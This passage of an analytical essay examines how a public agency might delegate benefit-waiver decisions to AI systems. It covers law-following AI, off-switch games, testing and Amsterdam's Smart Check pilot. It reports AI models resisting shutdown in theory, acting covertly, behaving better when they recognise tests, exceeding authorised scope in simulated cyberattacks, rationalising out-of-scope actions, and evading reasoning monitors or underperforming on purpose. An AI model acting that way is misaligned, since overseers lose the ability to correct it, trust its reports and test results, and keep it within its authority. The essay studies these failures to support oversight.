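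Rozenshtein doesn't think much of the Court's democratic argument that every executive decision should reflect the one person the nation chose. But he points out that, under this argument, a model that copies the president's preferences into millions of files looks like perfect accountability. Goldsmith asked why anyone should call that dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the system.

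The democratic case for following a president's wishes is good when he has adopted a policy. He can tell the Commissioner to propose a more generous regulation, claimants can challenge it, and voters can blame him for it. The case is much weaker when a model infers an opinion from his speeches about something else, because he never held that opinion and voters never heard it. Members of Congress were also elected, and they made waivers mandatory when the conditions are met. The president's wishes therefore deserve weight only within the choices the statute leaves open.

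Goldsmith also objected that presidents learn from deliberation. Officials who disagree may bring up facts the president didn't know, and a system that screens recommendations against his known views could remove the ones that would have changed his mind. Rozenshtein was not sure that human deliberation would remain necessary and called this an empirical question.

### Loyalty to the law

Slow and divided bureaucracies also contain people who refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about losing these people. They call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to instructions. A loyal agent may still be an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal and seems unlikely to cause trouble. They propose that governments use only agents designed to refuse illegal actions,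 even when their principal orders them.

In one example, a prison warden wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect. He forges a doctor's note, the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden personally under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

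O'Keefe and colleagues rely on language models' ability to read statutes and cases, whereas older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would translate a few rules into code. They think the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Before using an agent for sensitive government work, deployers would have to demonstrate that it follows the law. Courts could also set aside directives from agents that don't follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues oppose an outright ban on government AI agents, partly because citizens would lose faster services and partly because officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

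The proposal gives priority to core parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law and leaves open whether the system must obey other laws. Those core parts would cover the forged note, but perhaps not the waiver statute's rule about linguistic limitations. An agency that wants its system to follow benefits law would have to add that requirement and test for it separately.

#### Disputed law, unlawful orders and who interprets

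If the manager orders the system to ignore every letter in poor English, the order is plainly unlawful and the system should refuse. Cases are harder when lawyers disagree, as the agency and the Ninth Circuit did over whether a claimant's finances should count. A system that relied on its own legal judgement might decide that the Ninth Circuit was right and apply that court's reading everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that systems acting on their own unorthodox conclusions could destabilise the legal order.

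They find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. Federal judges already do something similar when they have to apply state law on a point the state's courts haven't settled. The system would have to ignore some accurate predictions, such as that a judge will take a bribe, that the evidence can be hidden or that the president will issue a pardon, because these affect who escapes punishment but not whether the act is legal. The method also helps little with rules that courts rarely consider. For example, a claimant who is wrongly granted a waiver has no reason to appeal.

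Predicting how courts would rule could also lead the system to disobey the agency's own regulation. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the appeals court covering Ohio would side with the widow. A human official in Ohio would still apply the regulation and might mention her doubts to the agency's lawyers. Caputo observes that when several readings fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. An official in a field office doesn't have that authority, and the software she uses shouldn't have it either.

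Someone inside the government must also have final authority over what the law means. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If a system accepts every such interpretation, a president can make an order "lawful" by having a lawyer approve it, but if it rejects any, software is overruling the president on a question of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this unresolved. They also fear giving judges too much power, since a single district judge's ruling could change how every system behaves at once. They suggest sending such disputes to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

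Under a cautious rule for waivers, the system would follow binding court rulings and published regulations, and would refuse an instruction only if no reasonable reading of the law permits it. It would record other doubts and pass them to the agency's lawyers. This rule would not stop an administration willing to publish a bad interpretation, so claimants would still depend on the courts and on officials who refuse to cooperate.

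It is also unclear whether developers can build such a system. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the proposal's technical feasibility and legal basis. Rozenshtein likes the idea but says researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. The system's goals would also remain uncertain, because testers can't try every kind of unlawful order. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't claim they reached a consensus.

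### A developer's rules against a government's orders

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a developer sets limits that a government won't accept. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account that the department was already using its Claude models under a special government policy. In September 2025 the department insisted on access to them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

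After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices on 4 March 2026 designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with different results.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck one of them down. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory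 Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised and necessary. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute was concerned with the company's actions regardless of its motives.

The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks that the model had reportedly refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"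 as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude and barring it from contractors' defence work, though the September ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

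The department has a reasonable democratic argument that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful military operations go ahead. But "all lawful uses" gives a lot of power to whoever decides what is lawful, which is initially the department. The majority's reasoning could also create a problem for law-following AI, because a vendor that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders has built in a restriction too, and the model might refuse an order that the department's lawyers had approved.

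When a vendor has stated its terms openly, a government that dislikes them can buy from another vendor, which seems better than blacklisting the first. Undisclosed limits are more dangerous because officials can't plan around them. An agency buying a system to handle waivers should get a written list of what the model will refuse, test the model against it, and have staff ready to handle the files it refuses.

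### Instructions that run out

Usually the problem is that the instructions don't cover the case, not that someone gives an unlawful order. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say whether every platform is acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may hire other agents. Kolt looks for answers in the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf.

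Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of agency law, an agent may do what the principal's words state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when it acts. An agent told to earn $1 million therefore can't assume that fraud is permitted just because nobody ruled it out. If an instruction is ambiguous and the agent has time to ask what it means, doing so is often the reasonable course.

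By the same approach, "clear the backlog by Friday" implies permission to do the simple files first, but not to refuse everyone. A private principal can usually approve an unauthorised act afterwards, but a public official can't approve something the statute never let her do. So the system should read her instructions in light of what she may lawfully ask for.

Kolt doubts that the incentives, monitoring and penalties usually used to control human agents will work on systems that are fast and hard to interpret. The threat of losing a job can't make a system ask for guidance, so alignment researchers have tried to give it a mathematical reason to ask.

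### What asking is worth

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Since the machine scores well only by serving preferences it can't see, it has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. Their 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game* reduces this to one decision, in which the machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide.

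Suppose a system is deciding whether to close a waiver file without writing to the claimant again. Let *U* be the value of closing it. There is a 70% chance that the claimant has no case and closing the file saves everyone's time (*U* = +10), and a 30% chance that closing it destroys a good claim (*U* = −20). Leaving the file open is worth 0.

- Acting alone is worth the average, E[*U*] = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
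- If the system asks an official who knows the truth, she allows the closure when it is good and stops it when it is bad. That is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The gain from asking is E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0), which here is 7 − 1 = 6. It can never be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*], the expected value of acting, and 0, the value of not acting. The gain is zero only if the system is already sure whether the act is good or bad.

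Real officials make mistakes, and whether the system should ask depends on how often they do. Suppose the official chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the closure is good or bad. She then allows a good closure with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. This is better than acting alone only while *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. If delay and staff time reduce the value of asking by 3, the limit falls to 3/13, or about 23%.

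The value of asking also depends on the kind of error the official makes. If questions are free, an official who approves everything produces the same result as the system acting alone. If she stops every bad closure but also blocks some good ones, asking is worth 7 − 7*r*, where *r* is the share of good closures she blocks. The system would do better by acting alone only if she blocked more than about 86% of them.

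#### Confidence removes the incentive

The system's reason to ask shrinks quickly as its doubt disappears. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20 and no penalty for asking, the numbers change as follows.

| Chance that closing is right | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect official | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
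| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A system that is 99% confident should ignore an official who errs one time in twenty, provided that its confidence is justified. But a system that had learned to look for a legal representative instead of hardship could be just as confident about a file where that shortcut fails, and it would stop asking when someone needed to correct it. Developers could build systems that keep a wide range of possibilities open, but they would then have to know which possibilities to include.

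#### Mistaken models of the official

The system also has to interpret what the official does. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that errors in the programmed range of possible goals can remove a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. If no goal that the machine considers possible would explain the command, it learns nothing useful from it. A waiver system might attribute an official's refusals to fatigue when she is applying a consideration that its designers left out.

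The philosopher Sven Neth makes two objections to the proof in "Off-switching not guaranteed" (2025). First, the proof assumes a particular kind of rational agent, and a machine of another kind might not value learning. Some well-known rules for making cautious choices can lead an agent to turn down free information. Second, even a machine that values learning might not be certain that deferring will reveal what people prefer, since an official may click "approve" only because the workday is almost over.

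#### What each side can't see

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2025) lets the machine and the person each see things that the other can't. When both play optimally, even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, if the system has read a scanned lease that the official's screen doesn't show, it may expect her to block a waiver that she would approve if she had seen the lease.

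The natural remedy is to show her the lease. More communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the machine defer less often. An official's private knowledge also causes problems if the system doesn't allow for it. She may stop a closure because of a court ruling last week that the system doesn't know about. The system may then count her decision as an error and ask her less often in future.

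Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a reason to defer even when it is sure that it is right. The machine has separate objectives for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and limiting its impact, and all of them rank above the task. Nayebi proves that, under stated assumptions, this works even when information is incomplete. But the proof requires the machine to have learned those objectives accurately, which an agency can't confirm by inspection. A system that puts deference first could also be very effective at helping people do wrong.

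Developers don't train today's language models to do these calculations, so an agency shouldn't let the system decide when a question is worth asking. The agency can do the calculations itself to decide where ordinary software must stop and wait for a person. Questions are most useful when a mistake would do serious harm, the right answer is in real doubt and the official can see the relevant documents. They must also go to the right person. If the manager's Friday deadline caused the doubt, asking the manager won't help, and the file should go to a lawyer or reviewer who isn't responsible for the backlog.

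## Testing what the system pursues before it holds power

The calculations about when a system should ask an official took for granted that somebody knows how often it would close a good claim. An agency has to find that out by testing, preferably before any claimant loses money. The cheap and harmless tests should come first, so that a bad system never gets near a real file:

1. past cases with agreed answers
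2. paired cases that differ in one irrelevant fact
3. cases that separate the statute's purpose from likely proxies
4. shadow running, in which the system decides real cases without effect
5. a limited trial in which its decisions count

### Tests on prepared files

For the first test, several officials independently decide a set of old waiver files, and the agency keeps those on which they agree as test cases. It can't rely on the original decisions as correct answers because local offices were so inconsistent. This test catches a system that misreads the regulation or can't total living expenses. It shows little about contested claims, because most of them are dropped when the officials disagree. The files should also be unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on a famous case like Quinlivan's.

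The next test uses pairs of files that differ in one fact that shouldn't matter. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a method based on this principle, in which the model's outcome must stay the same if a sensitive characteristic is changed, such as from a non-Western background to a Western one. Changing one field is often not enough, because background also affects other facts in the file, such as where a person lives. The method therefore uses estimates of how these facts affect one another.

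Testers of a waiver system could write the same letter in fluent and in broken English. Suppose they do this for 500 claims and the recommendation changes in 30. If the broken English does worse in 24 of the 30 and better in 6, chance is a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 700 tests if the system favored neither version. An even split would show no bias against either version, but 6% of the claims would still have changed outcome. Some of those changes may come from the model's ordinary randomness, which testers can measure by running identical files twice.

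Paired cases show only the effects of facts that somebody thought to vary. They also become unmanageable when facts matter in combination, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations.

The third test uses files in which the statute's purpose and a suspected shortcut, such as treating "represented" as a stand-in for "in hardship", lead to different answers. Twenty such files may be enough to expose a system that relies entirely on the shortcut, because it would get nearly all of them wrong. This is the most direct test for goal misgeneralisation, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Testers can find possible shortcuts by reading the files that the system got wrong in the first test and looking for what they have in common.

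### Shadow running and the limited trial

In shadow running, the system processes incoming files while officials decide them as usual, without seeing its answers. The agency learns how the system handles the real mix of claims, including those with missing pages or with letters that no tester would have invented. Reviewers should check the disagreements and also a random sample of the files on which the system and the official agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

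Shadow running can't show how people will react to the system; only a trial with real decisions can. Officials may stop reading files once a recommendation appears on their screens, and claimants' advisers will learn which phrases succeed. The agency should assign files at random to the system or the ordinary process, so that it can compare their results over the same months, and it should write down beforehand which results would make it stop the trial. Even then, a small trial will miss most rare failures, and some wrong refusals come to light only on appeal a year or two later.

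### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system has passed *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, an agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

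An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows 100 failures in 100,000 decisions. To lower that limit to 10 in 100,000, the agency would need 30,000 trials without a failure. If it sees one failure in 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 158 in 100,000.

The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 files came from people writing in broken English, a clean record limits the failure rate for them to about 3/60, or 5%. The trials must also be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 letters make 3,000 trials, but they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate letters, because a system that misunderstands one letter will probably misunderstand its rewordings too.

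Most importantly, the calculation assumes that live cases resemble the tests. If a new form offers everyone a free representative, the cases change, and a limit calculated from the old files no longer applies.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department took testing more seriously than most. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. At the time, caseworkers did this screening by hand. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases.

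The model scored each application on 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any score above 0.56. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that the labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

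The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depended on the choice.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
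| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. If the groups differ in how many applications warrant investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

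The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

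To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and did the opposite among cases that had not. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the correction widened a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias.

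Welfare recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council had already asked the city to drop the experiment, which they thought disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background.

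The city went ahead in 2023 with a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. In the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. It also claimed that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did and chose whom to investigate better than staff did.

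The pilot contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to flag. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The extra flags are fairly easy to explain, because a model wrongly flags more applications when fewer of them warrant investigation. Suppose it catches 60% of applications that warrant investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications warrant investigation, it flags 450, 300 of them correctly. If only 70 do, it flags 321, 42 of them correctly. Lighthouse Reports notes that Amsterdam could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Nobody has given a good explanation of why the bias reversed.

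Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 160 people. A 22% gap between equally large groups of men and women would then arise by luck more than one time in five. With 400 wrong flags, the chance would be about one in twenty. It was also difficult to compare the model with the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications.

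Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months, but he conceded the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

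Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first run is a partial counterexample, because it revealed bias without harming anyone. The pilot supports her claim, since the new bias appeared only when real applicants faced investigation. Stopping the pilot was reasonable, and its 1,600 applications were few compared with the scale of the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. But the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured and not systematically corrected.

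### Systems that can recognise a test

Smart Check worked from a short list of facts about each applicant, which would look much the same in a test and in real use. A language model reads everything in the file and may detect signs of a test, such as invented names or suspiciously tidy facts. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't require the model to be conscious. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

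Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from the user, and the rate of these actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test, so some of that improvement might not carry over to real use. In an experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

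This weakens the 3/*n* limit. If a system recognises a share *q* of its tests and never fails those, only the remaining (1 − *q*)*n* tests are informative, and the limit rises to 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). With 3,000 clean tests and a *q* of 20.6%, the agency must allow for about 126 failures in 100,000 decisions instead of 100. If *q* is 90%, it must allow for 1,000, and if the system recognises every test, the record gives no limit.

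Nobody knows *q*, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that recent models mention being tested more, although one measurement pointed the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports a significant increase. Anthropic calls the rates of test awareness in its Mythos 5 model "significant, and not always verbalized".

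Shadow running is the best remedy available to an agency. The files are real, and if the instructions and format match live use, a model that only makes recommendations has little evidence that it is being tested. A system that sends letters or changes records is harder to test this way, because the agency must simulate the effects of its actions, and the system may detect the simulation.

### Staying within authority

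A public body that acts beyond its legal powers, or *ultra vires*, acts unlawfully even if it means well. In a 1994 case about a county council's ban on stag hunting, the English judge John Laws explained that private people may do anything the law doesn't prohibit, but a public body needs positive legal authority for everything it does.

Some AI agents have behaved as if the private person's rule applied to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra's reasoning described an action as out of scope and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests ran without OpenAI's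 standard safeguards, and the institute said that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have affected some of its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This may be compatible with a higher rate of completed attacks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, so a more capable model can succeed more often without trying more often, and ordinary coding tasks probably offer less temptation. Neither result predicts very well how Astra would handle a backlog of waiver files.

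OpenAI judged the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, more harshly and shelved its release in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

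The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agency that judges a system by the number of files it clears would favour persistence.

Anthropic's latest results are more encouraging. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or go outside its set boundaries. It also got the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing has limits.

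Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so an official can't infer from it that her waiver files will be handled fairly, since a model that refused every claimant who writes in broken English could still be rated "low".

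Outsiders have not filled the gap. Anthropic mentions that the research organisation METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, but METR (2026) assessed whether the model could speed up AI research, not its alignment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the earlier rating, argues that the evidence does not fully support the reassurance, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the models judging alignment are so similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

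An agency therefore needs its own scope tests, which should distinguish two kinds of failure. A system told only to summarise files exceeds its instructions if it writes to a claimant for a missing bank statement, even though the agency may lawfully ask for the document. If the system starts recovery while a waiver request is pending, the agency itself has broken the law. Testers can prepare files that are easiest to finish by overstepping, add a tight deadline, and see what the system does. Given what OpenAI found about GPT-6.1 Astra's reporting, they should check the computer logs rather than rely on the system's own account.

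### Reasoning traces and interpretability

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace may show that a waiver system took bad spelling as a sign of dishonesty even though its final recommendation mentions only missing documents. OpenAI says that monitoring traces has helped it reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Several of its researchers also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

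A trace that reveals a fault is strong evidence of one, but how much a clean trace should reassure us depends on how often the monitor catches faults. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault and the monitor finds 80% of such faults, with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the monitor finds only 30% of them, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 7%. The reason written in the trace also may not be the one that produced the decision.

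Reasoning traces have become less useful with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do so more than that it tends to. OpenAI concludes that auditors need other methods besides reading traces.

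The trend may continue. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which repeat internal processing steps and so can do more computation without producing text. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

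Interpretability research examines a model's internal patterns rather than relying on what it writes. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicated that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This finding, which an error rate alone couldn't provide, suggests that telling the model the rule more clearly might not have helped. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising a test and run the test again. If misbehaviour increases, the earlier score overstated how well the model behaves.

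An agency that rents a model usually can't do this work, since the vendor keeps the parameters. It can require the vendor to provide its results as a condition of the contract, or choose a model with public parameters and hire people to examine it. Even complete access may not reveal how a model will behave. Amsterdam chose the type of model it used for Smart Check because it lets people see how each fact affects the score, but the developers still didn't foresee which applicants it would wrongly flag in the pilot.

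## Setting how much authority to give

Even if a waiver system passes every test, the agency will still have some doubt about what the system pursues. The agency can let the system decide everything, decide nothing, or choose within limits. Economists have studied this choice for human delegates since the 1970s. Their main finding is that a principal should give more authority to an agent who knows more and whose aims are closer to the principal's.

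### Knowledge and the final say

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't studied her subordinate's proposal usually approves it, because anything she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could overrule him.

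Their algebra carries over to waivers. Let *E* be the chance that an official works out the best answer to a file herself, and *e* the chance that the system finds an answer. Let α be the share of a file's full value that the public gets when the system picks the outcome it leans towards. Leaving aside the cost of the official's time:

- If the official has the final say, a file is worth *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. She decides when she knows the answer and otherwise approves the system's.
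- If the system has the final say, a file is worth *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*. She decides only when the system has no answer.

The difference is *Ee*(1 − α), so the final say matters only when both have an answer and the answers differ. Suppose the official would work out 60% of files, the system would answer 90%, and the system's answers are worth 80% of the best ones. Files are worth 0.89 on average if she has the final say and 0.78 if the system does. But if she is so busy that she works out only 10% of files, the figures are 0.75 and 0.73, so keeping formal authority hardly affects the results.

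Aghion and Tirole offer two main reasons for giving formal authority away. An agent whom nobody can overrule has more incentive to investigate carefully, and people are more willing to take a job that lets them make some decisions. Neither reason clearly applies to software, since a model reads the next letter just as carefully after an official overrules it. The main argument for giving a system the final say is therefore that it saves officials' time.

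They also advise principals to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to the principals themselves. That is risky advice for a government, because the claimant is neither the principal nor the agent in this model, and a debt that is trivial to the Treasury can be several months' income to her.

### Why limits beat both extremes

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of limited delegation in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal needs to choose a number, and the best number depends on facts that only the agent can see. The agent always prefers a somewhat higher number than the principal does. The principal can't correct this with bonuses or fines, but can limit in advance which numbers the agent may choose.

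*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the usual version of the problem, in which the best number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one it wanted. Holmström found that the principal should allow everything up to a cap. Below the cap, the principal accepts the agent's lean to benefit from its knowledge. An agent that wants to go higher must choose the cap, which is too high in some of those cases and too low in others, so its lean cancels out on average. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an unbroken permitted range is also best under more general assumptions if the two sides' preferences are close enough.

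In this invented example, the agency may waive any share of a debt from 0 to 1, although the real power is mostly about whether to collect at all. The right share is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The system knows the right share for every file but has a bias of 0.3 away from it, and nobody knows whether the bias favours claimants or the Treasury. The agency measures its loss by squared error.

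- A flat rule of waiving 50% of every debt has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.
- A caseworker who is typically 25 points off has a loss of 0.25², or 0.0625.
- A system free to choose any share has a loss of 0.072. In 70% of cases it is off by the full 0.3, and in the rest it reaches the end of the scale first: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.009.
- A system that must stay between 0.3 and 0.7 has a loss of 0.054. If it leans towards claimants, the 40% of cases where the right share is below 0.4 get 0.3 too much. All the others get 0.7, which adds only 0.018: 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.018.

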